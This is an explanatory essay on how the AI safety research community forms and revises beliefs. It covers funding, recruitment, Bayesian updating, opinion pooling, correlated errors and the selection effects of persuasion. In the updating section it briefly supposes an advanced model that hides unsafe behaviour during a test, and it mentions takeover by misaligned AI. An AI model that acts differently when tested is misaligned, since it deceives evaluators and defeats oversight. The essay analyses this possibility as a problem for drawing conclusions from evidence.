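# How Large Research Communities Such as AI Safety Update on Evidence

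## The AI safety research community and what it means for it to update

AI safety researchers study how to prevent or reduce harm from artificial intelligence. Their subjects range from the faults of chatbots already in use to the possibility that far more capable systems will escape human control, which some researchers think could end in human extinction. Researchers cannot test that possibility directly, so they form beliefs about it from tests on present models, forecasts and argument. They belong to a community whose members often know one another, read the same websites and depend on the same few donors. Such a community may or may not be good at revising its beliefs when evidence arrives. Philosophers, statisticians and psychologists have long studied the same question in other groups, and AI safety is a useful case because the community's beliefs already influence a good deal of spending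 and policy.

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety, so any statement about what "the field" believes depends on who is included in it. Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, uses "AI safety" for the whole effort to prevent and mitigate harms from AI, including company procedures and government standards. He uses "alignment" for the narrower technical problem of ensuring that what a highly capable system aims at and does stays acceptably compatible with human values, even under adversarial conditions. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, argue that defining AI safety as any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI clashes with how researchers and organisations in the field talk about their own work.

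### Size, money and meeting places

The latest dated head count of the AI safety field, from September 2025, was about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. The corresponding estimate for 2022 was 400. These figures are rough. They are based on staff pages, LinkedIn and published output, with an intuitive guess at the end, and they leave out people who do safety work at organizations that don't describe themselves as safety organizations. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI said the center had about 18 technical staff, while the count listed 10. As of April 2026, training fellowships were on course to graduate 2,000 to 2,500 people that year, around twice the total head count.

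The largest private donor is Coefficient Giving, known until November 2025 as Open Philanthropy. Most of its money comes from Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Forbes India's *Change agents*, they also put $30 million into OpenAI's non-profit in 2017 and invested in Anthropic in 2021. *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, in the AI publication Transformer, reports that Coefficient Giving has granted more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of transformative AI. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder. *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a running list of donors, shows Coefficient Giving more than doubling its donations in 2026. In *Support Us*, the research group Epoch AI lists a single $22.7 million grant from Coefficient Giving in October 2026.

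Governments and companies now fund AI safety research too. According to *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, one author's dataset of 323 events between 2005 and June 2026, government funding overtook philanthropy in about 2023. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported that OpenAI gave $7.5 million in February to the Alignment Project, a fund that the UK's AI Security Institute created, bringing the fund to more than £27 million. However, the OpenAI Foundation has published no way to apply for AI safety grants, according to Manifund, a funding platform.

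AI safety researchers work at AI companies, at non-profits such as Redwood Research and METR (which tests advanced models for dangerous abilities), in some university groups and in government institutes. New people mostly enter the field through training programmes. The best known, MATS, pairs early-career researchers with mentors, and Transformer reports that applications to MATS have grown roughly twentyfold in three years. Results tend to appear first on preprint servers, which post papers before peer review, or on two linked web forums, LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum. The Alignment Forum is more selective, and a job in alignment research is not enough to become a member without earning "significant trust" from existing members.

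### A socially recruited field

Many people in AI safety came to it through friends, courses and persuasive arguments. In 2024, Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy published an ethnographic study of how this works. They argue that overlapping communities have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge. It grew out of effective altruism (a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources), longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly for what people should do now) and the study of existential risk. In a 2025 talk at UC Santa Cruz, Ahmed listed four sites where this community recruits members while producing knowledge: career advice and web forums, AI forecasting, safety research itself, and prize competitions.

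The study opens with an imagined undergraduate whose story shows the merging from the inside. She joins a student society, reads *Superintelligence* (the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of advanced AI), and finds the forums. She becomes persuaded there that working at a company that builds language models would do good, so she takes a job at one, and in the evenings she reads safety papers posted on the same forums. None of these steps is unreasonable, but most later evidence reaches her through the same people who gave her the reasons for joining.

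Shazeda Ahmed, a critic of the field's influence, describes its ideas as "pretty niche" in UCLA DataX's *7 Questions With Shazeda Ahmed* and worries that philanthropically funded journalists carry them into newsrooms. Her account is more useful for understanding how people join the field than for judging what they believe, and it can make them seem to agree more than they do. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of 17 interviews with AI safety experts, found that many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI, but that there was more opposition to this view than the interviewer had expected.

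Transformer's article reports that researchers, funders and company staff live in a few cities, chiefly in the San Francisco Bay Area and London, and that they work, socialise and sometimes live together. The people it interviewed gave practical reasons for this. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was choosing members for a new team, said that strangers have to be vetted, unlike acquaintances. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, said that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, a very long time at the pace of AI. Another reason is shared context. When the AI professor David Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they did not publish in ordinary machine-learning venues, one common reply was that everybody they wanted to talk to was already working with them.

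That last reply also describes what critics complain about. Transformer argues that ideas in a network this close get too little scrutiny and that a few of them come to dominate. It documents the ties well, with names and job histories, but its evidence that they distort belief is mostly the opinions of people it quotes. Navaie offers slightly firmer evidence. He checked whether ten alignment papers cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break their central claim, and none did. But he was the only coder, and with just ten papers, the true share that do could still be as high as 28%.

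But the close network no longer makes up most of the field, at least as measured by published papers. A language model classified every paper accepted at the three main machine-learning conferences by its title and abstract. It labelled 9 as AI safety in 2019 and 999 in 2026, with one of that year's conferences still to come. In 2019, five of the nine had a traceable link to a dedicated safety organisation or funder. In 2026, about 150 of 954 did. The method misses some links, but that can't explain much of such a wide gap. "Socially recruited" describes the core of AI safety, which sets much of the field's agenda, better than it describes the many university researchers who now publish on its topics.

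### How one person updates

Updating means changing a degree of belief in response to evidence, by the amount the evidence warrants. Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, fixes that amount, and it is easiest to use with odds. Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a belief of 20% is odds of 1 to 4. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule then reads:

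new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose a researcher gives 20% to the claim that a new training method makes models more honest, and then an experiment supports the claim. She thinks such a result had a 60% chance if the method works and a 20% chance if it doesn't, so the likelihood ratio is 3. Her odds rise from 1:4 to 3:4, a probability of about 43%. If the experiment had gone against the method, the ratio would have been 40% to 80%, or one half, and her odds would have fallen to 1:8, about 11%.

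Before the experiment she could have worked out that the favourable result had a 28% chance. The average of 43% and 11%, weighted by the chances of the two results, is 20%, which is where she started. This average always equals the starting estimate, so a person who updates properly can't expect beforehand to end up more or less worried. If she can foresee which way next year's evidence will change her estimate, she should change it now.

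The rule also shows why it is a mistake to count the same evidence more than once. If three friends each tell our researcher about the experiment she has already read, each telling has a likelihood ratio of 1, and she should stay at 43%. If she mistakes these for reports of three new experiments, she multiplies her odds by 3 three more times and arrives at 95%.

People who follow the rule can still disagree, because they may assign different likelihood ratios. Navaie stresses that an advanced model might hide unsafe behaviour during a test, a problem peculiar to this field. Suppose a model passes. One researcher thinks a safe model passes 90% of the time and an unsafe one 30%, so for her the pass multiplies the odds of safety by 3. Another thinks an unsafe model would detect the test and also pass 90% of the time, so for him the ratio is 1 and the pass is no evidence either way. He may be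 right, but he can't count both a pass and a failure as evidence of danger, because if one result is more probable from an unsafe model, the other must be less probable.

### Checking beliefs against outcomes

A single belief of 43% is hard to fault afterwards, because the claim turns out either true or false. A series of beliefs is easier to judge. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the things she calls 80% likely happen. The Brier score measures accuracy more generally. It is the average, over all the questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the thing happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and zero is perfect.

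Suppose Ann, Ben and Carla each forecast the same ten events, five of which happen. Ann says 50% every time. Her calibration is perfect, but her score is 0.25, which anyone could get without knowing anything. Ben says 80% for five events, four of which happen, and 20% for the other five, one of which happens. He is also perfectly calibrated, and he scores 0.16 because he has distinguished likely events from unlikely ones. Carla sorts the events as Ben does but says 100% and 0%. Her two misses add a full point each, so her score, averaged over ten questions, is 0.20. Her overconfidence makes her score worse than Ben's, though it is still better than Ann's.

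Forecasts can be scored only once the answers are known. If humans went extinct, nobody would be left to score the forecasts about it, and forecasts about AI in 2050 will take decades to score. A community can check its record on nearer questions, such as next year's test results, but must then judge how well that record predicts its accuracy on the distant ones.

### Three ways for an average to move

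A research community has no mind of its own, so saying that "the field now thinks this more likely" is shorthand for a claim about its members. The natural interpretation is that the weighted average of their probabilities has risen. The weights can be equal, as in an opinion survey, or they can follow money and influence, which is closer to what decides which research gets done. The average can change because members change their minds, because people join or leave, or because weight shifts from some members to others.

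If 80 of 100 researchers put the chance of some AI disaster at 10% and the other 20 put it at 60%, the average estimate is 20%.

| What happens next | Who believes what | New average |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 | 80 people at 25%, 20 at 82% | 36% |
| 60 newcomers join who already believe 60% | 80 people at 10%, 80 at 60% | 35% |
| 60 of the less worried leave | 20 people at 10%, 20 at 60% | 35% |
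| The more worried 20 come to control half the money | 80 people at 10%, 20 at 60%, each group with half the weight | 35% |

These histories would be hard to tell apart from the averages alone, but people updated only in the first. The average can also end up unchanged when many people have updated. If 100 people at 30% all fall to 20% on good evidence, and 50 newcomers at 50% then join, the average returns to 30%.

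The growth of AI safety makes this a practical problem. If the head counts are right, at least 700 of the 1,100 people in the field in 2025, or 64%, were not in it in 2022, though some of the rise may come from better counting. Surveys taken in those two years would mostly reach different people. Influence within the field is also shifting, sometimes for reasons unconnected with evidence about risk. *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*, in The Next Web, reports that Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. The listings could greatly increase the influence of whatever the new donors already believe, even though a share listing is no evidence about whether alignment is hard.

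A field can become more accurate through changes in its membership. Newcomers may have weighed the evidence well before they joined, and people with worse judgement may leave. This is one reason to distinguish group rationality, meaning how well the group as a whole reaches true beliefs, from how well each member reasons. But if the community itself persuaded the newcomers, their agreement is only weak evidence that it was right. Telling these cases apart requires surveying the same people over years, including those who have left.

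In *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, philosophical, strategic and mathematical work on foundations fell from 67% of recorded events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026, while technical safety work rose to about 60%. (The early period has only nine events, and the author warns that the counts partly reflect what was easy to collect.) This apparent learning could have happened in any of three ways. Theorists may have looked at large language models and concluded that their old approach would not work. So many engineers may have joined the field that the theorists became a small minority without changing their views. Or donors may have stopped funding theory, which is part of the author's own explanation.

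## Combining many judgements into one

Aggregation combines several people's judgements into one by a fixed rule, without their having to talk. Examples include taking a weighted average, a majority vote or the median answer to a survey. The choice of rule matters because the same opinions can produce very different group beliefs. Some rules that look sensible for a single decision also give strange results when a group has to keep revising its belief.

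### Majority votes

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, studied groups that settle a yes-or-no question by majority vote. He assumed that every member has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the members' errors are independent, so learning that one member is wrong doesn't change the chance that any other is. Under these assumptions, a larger group (counting only odd numbers, to avoid ties) is more likely to have a correct majority, and the chance approaches certainty as the group grows. This result is known as Condorcet's jury theorem.

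Suppose each member is right 60% of the time. With three voters, the majority is right 65% of the time, with 11 about 75%, and with 101 about 98%. The votes behave like tosses of a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, where heads is a correct vote. In 101 tosses you expect about 61 heads, and fewer than 51 is very unlikely. But if each member is right only 40% of the time, the majority of 101 voters is right just 2% of the time.

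Independence requires more than preventing members from influencing one another's votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) points out that even with a secret ballot, members' errors can be correlated because they read the same misleading report or learned the same methods. Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that the independence assumption fails in courtrooms and in many expert panels.

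Shared evidence limits how accurate a large group can be. Suppose that the available evidence is good on four out of five questions, and each member has a two-in-three chance of being right on those. On the fifth, the evidence is misleading, and each member's chance is one in three. Members are still right 60% of the time overall. A majority of 11 members is now right about 73% of the time, hardly worse than before. But a majority of 101 is right only 80% of the time, and so is a majority of a million, because a large group gets the misleading question wrong almost every time. The size of the majority doesn't show which question is misleading, because about two thirds of the members agree on every question, whether they are right or wrong.

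Condorcet's assumption of equal ability matters too. A member who is right 80% of the time does better alone than in a majority vote with two colleagues who are each right 60% of the time, since the majority is right only 74% of the time. A fast-growing field could therefore lose accuracy by giving every newcomer an equal vote, but excluding people could also reduce accuracy, because it's usually unclear who the better judges are.

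### What correlated errors cost

Correlated errors are mistakes that members share because they rely on the same evidence, assumptions or people. Suppose n people each estimate a quantity, their errors vary equally widely, and every pair of errors has the same correlation r, where 0 means that the errors are unrelated and 1 means that everyone makes the same error. The variance of an estimate is the average squared distance of its error from the typical error. If the errors are independent, averaging divides the variance by n. If they are correlated, averaging divides it by a smaller number:

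effective number of judgements = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

If 1,000 people's errors have a correlation, r, of 0.1 with one another, the group counts as about ten independent people. As the group grows, this effective number approaches 1/r but never exceeds it. *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) traces the formula for the effective number to the statistician Leslie Kish, who used it in 1965 to correct for similar answers within clustered samples.

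| People | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 16.8 | 9.2 | 3.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.6 | 9.9 | 3.3 |

If the correlation among AI safety researchers were 0.1 (a figure chosen only for illustration), the field's growth from about 400 people in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025 would have raised its effective number from 9.8 to 9.9. Halving the correlation would have roughly doubled that number. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) likewise concluded that a set of dependent sources, such as several experts, is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. The effective number can still overstate the group's value, because the formula covers only the scatter of the errors. If everyone is too optimistic by the same amount on every question, averaging more people's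 judgements will not remove that error.

Correlated errors also make unanimity weaker evidence. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (2026) simulates panels of 14 AI advisers, each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, all 14 would be wrong on about one question in 20 million. With a correlation of 0.2, this happens on about one question in 2,000, and with 0.5, on about one in 66.

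Researchers can measure such effects in groups of language models because they control what information each copy receives. Bertalanič and Fortuna gave hard arithmetic word problems to 30 copies of a small model and let them revise their answers. When the copies received one another's answers, the group's final answers were as varied as those of about 1.8 independent copies. When each copy revised its answer alone, the figure was about 6. Mixing models from different developers made the answers less correlated, but changing how the copies communicated did not take the group past its upper limit.

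Li, Tao and colleagues (2026), in *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, instead varied the evidence. Three copies of a model forecast 375 events from Polymarket, a site where people bet on the future. For each question, the researchers gave all three copies the most relevant half of the documents and divided the rest among them. The copies then exchanged reasons and forecast again. Their combined forecasts had a Brier score of 0.178, which was 12–18% better than the strongest comparison methods. Most of the benefit of discussion disappeared when every copy received the same documents. This is only suggestive for a research community, because people differ from copies of a model in many ways, but it fits the formula, which implies that three readers of the same documents count for little more than one.

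### Pooling probabilities

A vote discards degrees of belief, since a researcher at 51% and another at 99% both vote yes. An opinion pool combines the probabilities themselves. The linear pool is their ordinary average, with or without weights. The logarithmic pool averages the logarithms of the odds and converts the result back to a probability. The median is the middle probability. Extremizing, done after pooling, moves the group's probability further from a neutral starting point, often 50%, for instance by multiplying its log odds by 1.5.

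The rules can disagree a good deal. Suppose five researchers put the chance of some AI disaster at 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%.

| Rule | Group's probability |
|---|---|
| Linear pool | 25% |
| Logarithmic pool | 14% |
| Median | 10% |
| Logarithmic pool, log odds multiplied by 1.5 | 6% |

So two headlines about what "the field" believes could differ by a factor of four even though they use the same five answers. The researcher at 90% contributes 18 of the linear pool's 25 percentage points. The logarithmic pool gives more influence to people near 0% or 100%. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), the logarithmic pool of 0.1% and 50% is about 3%, while their ordinary average is 25%. If one person says exactly zero and everyone else is below 100%, the logarithmic pool is zero. The median hardly depends on extreme answers. The researcher at 90% could go to 99.9%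 without moving it, which limits the error if she is careless or exaggerating but loses information if she has learned something the others haven't. Medians also improved accuracy in a 2022 forecasting tournament on existential risks.

One reason to extremize is that each forecaster may have only part of the evidence. Each will then stay closer to the starting point than a person who had all of it, and so will their average. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) interprets the logarithmic pool as averaging the forecasters' evidence. But if they hold separate pieces of evidence, the group should add the pieces up, and extremizing partly does this.

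How much to extremize depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) recommends extremizing heavily when forecasts come from widely different sources and only a little when they come from people who work closely together. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) reports that extremizing has generally improved simple averages in practice, but that the averages of teams of superforecasters (generalist forecasters with a record of high accuracy in short-range tournaments) often need very little or none. A close-knit research community is probably more like these teams than like a crowd of strangers, at least in how much evidence its members share.

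### Pools and new evidence

When new evidence arrives, a group's members can update their beliefs and then pool them, or pool them first and then update the pooled belief. A pooling method commutes with updating if both orders give the same result. Statisticians call this property external Bayesianity.

The linear pool doesn't have this property. In the earlier example of a hundred researchers, 80 at 10% and 20 at 60%, the average rose from 20% to 36% when they all updated on evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. A reader who knows only the published 20% and applies the same ratio to it gets 43%. The logarithmic pool starts at 16% and rises to 36% whether the researchers update individually or the reader updates the pooled figure.

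This matters in practice because new evidence can arrive between surveys. If a community publishes a linear average in January and important results appear in March, nobody can work out the new average without going back to the individual answers. With a logarithmic pool, anyone who knows the likelihood ratio can work out the new result from the published one. The same is true of the median of an odd number of people's probabilities on a yes-or-no question, because applying the same likelihood ratio to every probability keeps them in the same order. For questions with many possible outcomes, *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) reports that a logarithmic pool always commutes with updating if its weights add up to one. It also cites a proof that no other rule does, provided that the group's probability for an outcome depends only on the outcome and on the members' probabilities for it.

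The reader's 43% has some merit, however. Suppose the evidence was 60% likely if the disaster is coming and 20% likely if it isn't. The more worried researchers would then have given the evidence a 44% chance of appearing, and the others only 24%. If the group shifts weight towards the people who predicted the evidence better, the worried minority's weight rises from 20% to 31%, and the weighted average of the updated beliefs is exactly the reader's 43%. External Bayesianity keeps the weights fixed, so the group learns nothing about who is the better judge. *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) holds that external Bayesianity is not appealing for people who start from different beliefs, and proposes a weaker condition that linear pooling can meet.

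Logarithmic pooling can give different totals depending on how the outcomes are divided. Suppose one researcher gives 16% to a takeover by misaligned AI and 4% to a catastrophe caused by people misusing AI, while another gives 4% and 16%. Both put the total at 20%. If the group logarithmically pools the three outcomes (takeover, misuse, neither), it gets about 8% for each catastrophe and a total of about 17%. If it pools only the probability of any catastrophe, it gets 20%. Linear pooling gives 20% both ways. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) cites a result that no formula both produces consistent totals and gives the same answer whether people update before or after pooling. Adopting one person's opinions would do both, but that is hardly aggregation. The paper also cites statisticians who were untroubled by this because a group need not behave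 like a person.

Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, connect the consistent totals with fairness, because the person who chooses the questions cannot change a linear pool's answer about one event by adding or removing others. They think linear pooling is defensible as a fair representation of what members believe, but not as a way of making the group's belief reflect the evidence. For that purpose they recommend logarithmic pooling (which they call geometric) if the members' information is shared, and a rule that multiplies the members' probabilities if it is private. It is difficult to know which case a group is in.

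### Same numbers, different evidence

Suppose two researchers both start at 20% on some claim and both reach 43%, which takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3. If they read the same experiment, the group has one piece of evidence and should say 43%. If they read two independent experiments, the likelihood ratios multiply, so the odds become 1/4 × 3 × 3, or 9:4, and the group should say 69%. If their evidence partly overlaps, the answer is in between. For example, if each likelihood ratio of 3 came from a shared result worth 1.5 and a private result worth 2, the combined evidence is worth 1.5 × 2 × 2 = 6, and the group should say 60%.

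A rule that uses only the two final numbers cannot distinguish these cases. Its inputs are 43% and 43% in each case, so it must give the same answer, which can be right in at most one of them. The linear pool, the logarithmic pool and the median all give 43%. Extremizing away from 50% would move the group's estimate below 43%, but independent evidence calls for moving it up, further from the 20% where both researchers began.

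The problem becomes worse when one person knows something that the rest don't. Suppose only one of the two researchers has seen the experiment, so she is at 43% and her colleague is still at 20%. Their combined evidence supports 43%, but the logarithmic pool gives 30%. In a group of a hundred with one informed member, it gives 20.2%. Multiplicative pooling avoids this dilution by counting each member's evidence in full. But if all hundred have read the same experiment, it counts that experiment a hundred times and leaves the group practically certain. *Dual Boundary Condition Inference* (2026) sets out the two requirements behind these rules, one for what the pool should do when everyone learns the same thing and one for when only one member learns something.

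Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, compares combining judgements to interpreting several medical tests. If a false positive on one test makes a false positive on another more likely, a patient who treats the tests as independent will change his mind too much. If the tests detect different subtypes of a disease, they complement each other. The patient needs to know how the tests are related to combine their results properly. A community surveying its members should likewise ask what they first believed, what changed their minds and by how much, not just for their final probabilities. The final probabilities alone are not enough to combine the answers correctly.

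Members could also show one another their evidence. If they share all of it, the aggregation problem largely goes away, since everyone can update on everything. If they share only some, the group can end up worse off than if its members had voted without sharing any. Bauer and Haret (2026) give an example in *You All Need to Hear This*. Of nine pieces of evidence, five favour option A and four favour option B, so A is the better choice. Three people draw three pieces each. Two of them have more evidence for A and one has more for B, so a majority vote would correctly choose A. The dissenter then tries to correct the others by revealing her two pieces of evidence for B. Both are new to her colleagues, who now each have three pieces for B and two for A. Everyone now agrees on B, so nobody has a reason to reveal anything more.

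The same model gives better results for large groups. Condorcet's theorem is the special case in which people vote before anyone speaks. When discussion starts, the dissenters' evidence may swing a large group to the wrong option, but Bauer and Haret show that if enough supporters of the right option remain, they become the new dissenters, reveal their own evidence and are likely to bring the group back. This depends on somebody still disagreeing openly after the first swing and on people counting each piece of evidence only once. The second condition is harder to meet in a field where the same result reaches everyone through a dozen posts than it is in a model.

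### Judging an argument step by step

Beliefs about AI risk often rest on arguments with several steps, so a group may have to judge the steps as well as the conclusion. This produces a puzzle that philosophers call the discursive dilemma. Suppose three researchers consider two premises. One is that by 2100 someone will build AI capable of overpowering humanity. The other is that such AI would have aims that conflict with human survival. The conclusion is that by 2100 humanity will face a hostile AI able to overpower it, and all three researchers agree that this is true if and only if both premises are.

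| | AI able to overpower humanity by 2100? | Would its aims conflict with human survival? | Hostile AI able to overpower humanity by 2100? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tom | Yes | No | No |
| Ines | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each researcher is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects what follows from them. In 2002 the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that this is not just a defect of majority voting. They considered any group of two or more people who judge at least two logically unconnected premises, the combination of the premises, and the negations of all these. They then asked for a rule that meets the following conditions:

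- The rule works for every combination of views that consistent members with an opinion on everything might hold.
- All members count equally.
- The group's verdict on each statement depends only on the members' verdicts on that statement, and in the same way for every statement.
- The group accepts either each statement or its negation, and never contradicts itself.

List and Pettit proved that no rule meets all of them. The table is enough to show this for three people. Since the rule treats all members equally and all statements alike, whether the group accepts a statement can depend only on how many people accept it. Exactly two people accept the first premise, two accept the second, and two accept that the conclusion is false. If two are enough, the group accepts both premises and denies the conclusion, which is a contradiction. If two are not enough, the group rejects all three statements.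 It must then accept that both premises are false and that the conclusion is true, which is also a contradiction.

A group therefore has to give something up. If it votes on the premises and derives the conclusion, it no longer treats all statements alike, and here it would announce a danger that two of its three members don't believe in. The result may also depend on how someone has divided the argument into premises. If the group votes only on the conclusion, it avoids the contradiction by having no collective view of the premises. That is a serious loss for a group that wants to keep updating, because much of the evidence about AI bears on a premise. If a new experiment showed that capable systems reliably keep the aims their developers intended, a group with a record of its premises would know which one to reconsider, while a group that had voted only on the conclusion would have to go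 through the whole argument again.

Using probabilities reduces the dilemma but doesn't remove it. Suppose Maya gives 90% to each premise, Tom gives 90% and 10%, and Ines gives 10% and 90%, and each treats the premises as independent. Their probabilities for the conclusion are 81%, 9% and 9%, which average 33%. But the average probabilities for the premises are both 63%, and their product is 40%. The linear pool is consistent, but the premises are dependent in it, although every member considers them independent. Dietrich and List count this failure to preserve independence among the objections to linear pooling, but they add that logarithmic and multiplicative pooling share it, and that some judgements of independence are accidental and not worth preserving. Anyone who reports a group estimate for a long argument should therefore say whether it comes from averaging the members' probabilities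 for the conclusion or from multiplying their average probabilities for the steps.

### Whether diversity can beat ability

If shared errors do so much harm, a group might do better by choosing different kinds of people than by choosing the best people. Lu Hong and Scott Page made a well-known case for this in 2004. In their computer model, problem-solvers look for the highest number on a large ring of random numbers. Each has a short list of step sizes, such as 2, 5 and 11, and moves ahead by one of these steps whenever that leads to a higher number. Team members take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until nobody can find a higher number. Teams of randomly chosen solvers did better on average than teams of the individually best solvers. The best solvers tended to have similar step sizes, so they got stuck in the same places.

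Hong and Page also proved a theorem, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". It assumes that no single solver always finds the best answer and that, wherever one solver gets stuck, another can make progress. Under these assumptions, if the pool of solvers is large enough, a random team of a certain size will almost certainly beat a team of the same size drawn from the pool's best performers.

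The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem assumes nearly everything it is supposed to prove. Under its assumptions, a large enough random team is almost sure to include every kind of solver needed to reach the best answer. The team of top performers, drawn from an enormous pool, consists of copies of the single best solver, who sometimes gets stuck. Thompson also argued that the random teams succeeded in the computer model because of their randomness, not their diversity.

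Defenders answered that a mathematically simple theorem can still identify something real, and that this one shows why people who get stuck in the same places gain little from working together. In 2019 the philosopher Daniel Singer argued that diversity does explain the computer results, because random selection produces a team with different methods. The same year, Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues found a more damaging limit. Neighbouring numbers on Hong and Page's ring are unrelated, so a solver who does well on one ring has no real expertise to apply to another. When the researchers made the rings smoother, so that success on one problem predicted success on others, teams of the best solvers could do better than random ones.

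Thompson is right that the theorem cannot show that diverse groups usually beat able ones, and later simulations show that whether they do depends on the problem. Hong and Page's model also differs from a field such as AI safety, because its solvers always recognise a higher number when a teammate finds one. Researchers trying to make a program run faster are in much the same position, because they can time it. Researchers who disagree about the chance of a catastrophe in 2060 have no such test, so a different perspective may give them a better answer without their recognising it.

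For forecasts, a narrower claim about diversity follows from arithmetic. The squared error of a group's average forecast equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. If two people forecast 40% and 80% for an event that then happens, their squared errors are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. Their average forecast of 60% has a squared error of 0.16, which is lower by the variance of 0.04. Adding a third person who forecast 10% doubles the variance to about 0.08, but it also doubles the group's squared error to about 0.32. Diverse forecasts improve an average when their errors lie on opposite sides of the truth, but the third forecast was too low, like the first two.

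## How recruitment by persuasion shapes what a community believes

A community that recruits by argument is made up mostly of people the argument convinced, and a rule for combining judgements can use only the judgements of those who are present. This creates a selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people observed have been filtered by something related to the question. Members can therefore agree almost unanimously even when each of them has thought hard and honestly.

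### Trammell's argument

The economist Philip Trammell described the problem in a blog post called "But have they engaged with the arguments?", a question believers in an unusual claim often ask about its critics. One of his examples is the claim that AI safety research is the best use of philanthropic money. Someone who hears a first round of arguments for it either finds them convincing enough to continue or drops the subject. If she continues, she raises objections and hears a second round in reply, and so on. How convincing she finds each round depends partly on its quality and partly on chance. Few people hear the later rounds without having found the earlier ones convincing, so most people who know the case in depth believe it. Trammell says that if people chosen at random had to hear the whole case, most would not be persuaded.

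He finds the effect more disturbing when the argument is a long chain of plausible steps. Suppose 1,000 people start on an argument with ten steps, 90% of those who reach each step accept it, and the rest leave. Then 100 people leave at the first step, 90 at the second and 81 at the third, and 349 (35%) reach the end. With twenty steps, only 12% would. Everyone who finishes believes the conclusion. They also know that nine out of ten people who considered each step accepted it, so any objection to a particular step looks eccentric, even though 651 of the original 1,000 people rejected one of the steps.

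People who accept every step of an argument will agree with its conclusion whether or not it is true, so their agreement is not evidence for it (the likelihood ratio is 1). The share of people who accept every step, out of all those who start the argument, would be more informative. If people accept each of ten steps 95% of the time when the conclusion is true and 90% of the time when it is false, about 60% finish in the first case and 35% in the second. But nobody has counted the people who started, so a community of 600 believers could have come from about 1,000 starters or about 1,720.

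When people leave, the community also loses their objections. Suppose the seventh step contains a subtle error that one person in ten would notice. Of the 100 people in the original 1,000 who would notice it, 47 leave at earlier steps for other reasons and 53 leave at the seventh. None of the 349 who remain has noticed the error, so the community has lost the people most likely to look for evidence of it. One reader of Trammell's post added that a movement with an implausible early step will face fewer objections to its later ones, because the critical people have already left.

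However, the same figures are compatible with a true conclusion. If all ten steps are sound and each person has a 10% chance of misjudging each step, about 65% of people will reject the conclusion by mistake. Trammell's argument therefore doesn't show that the believers are wrong. Believers can also correctly reply that dissenters' silence is not a refutation, since someone who left at the third step without explanation has shown nothing about that step. But the shortage of published refutations doesn't support the conclusion either, because people who think an idea is silly seldom spend months writing about it. Believers have to judge the steps on their merits, without counting one another's agreement as further evidence.

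### Why people leave

Real arguments about AI are less like a chain than the example suggests. Someone who gives each of ten independent steps a 90% chance should give the conclusion about a 35% chance, and may still think that is reason enough to work on the problem. Someone else may reject a step but stay in the field because a different argument convinces them. The disagreements among the experts interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* suggest that many people stay without accepting every claim.

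People also leave because they are bored or busy. Suppose 10% leave at each of ten steps, but only half of them reject the step and the others would have accepted it. About 35% would remain at the end, but about 60% would have accepted all ten steps if everyone had stayed. Organisers of university AI safety groups struggle with this attrition. They recommend serving dinner to keep people coming, and report that few participants finish coding exercises at home. But these reasons for leaving are hard to separate from disbelief, because a student who finds the first reading far-fetched may say that she has too much coursework.

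A Finnish data scientist who helped run her country's effective altruism group has described the reasons she gave for not engaging with AI risk. At first she said she hadn't read enough about it to have an opinion. Later she told herself she wasn't talented enough to work on it, and later still that other risks mattered more. An observer would have recorded three reasons that had little to do with the arguments, but she came to think she had been avoiding a subject she found unconvincing and was anxious about. When she asked her friends what they had read before AI risk convinced them, the most common answer was that they had started reading because they had always thought it important.

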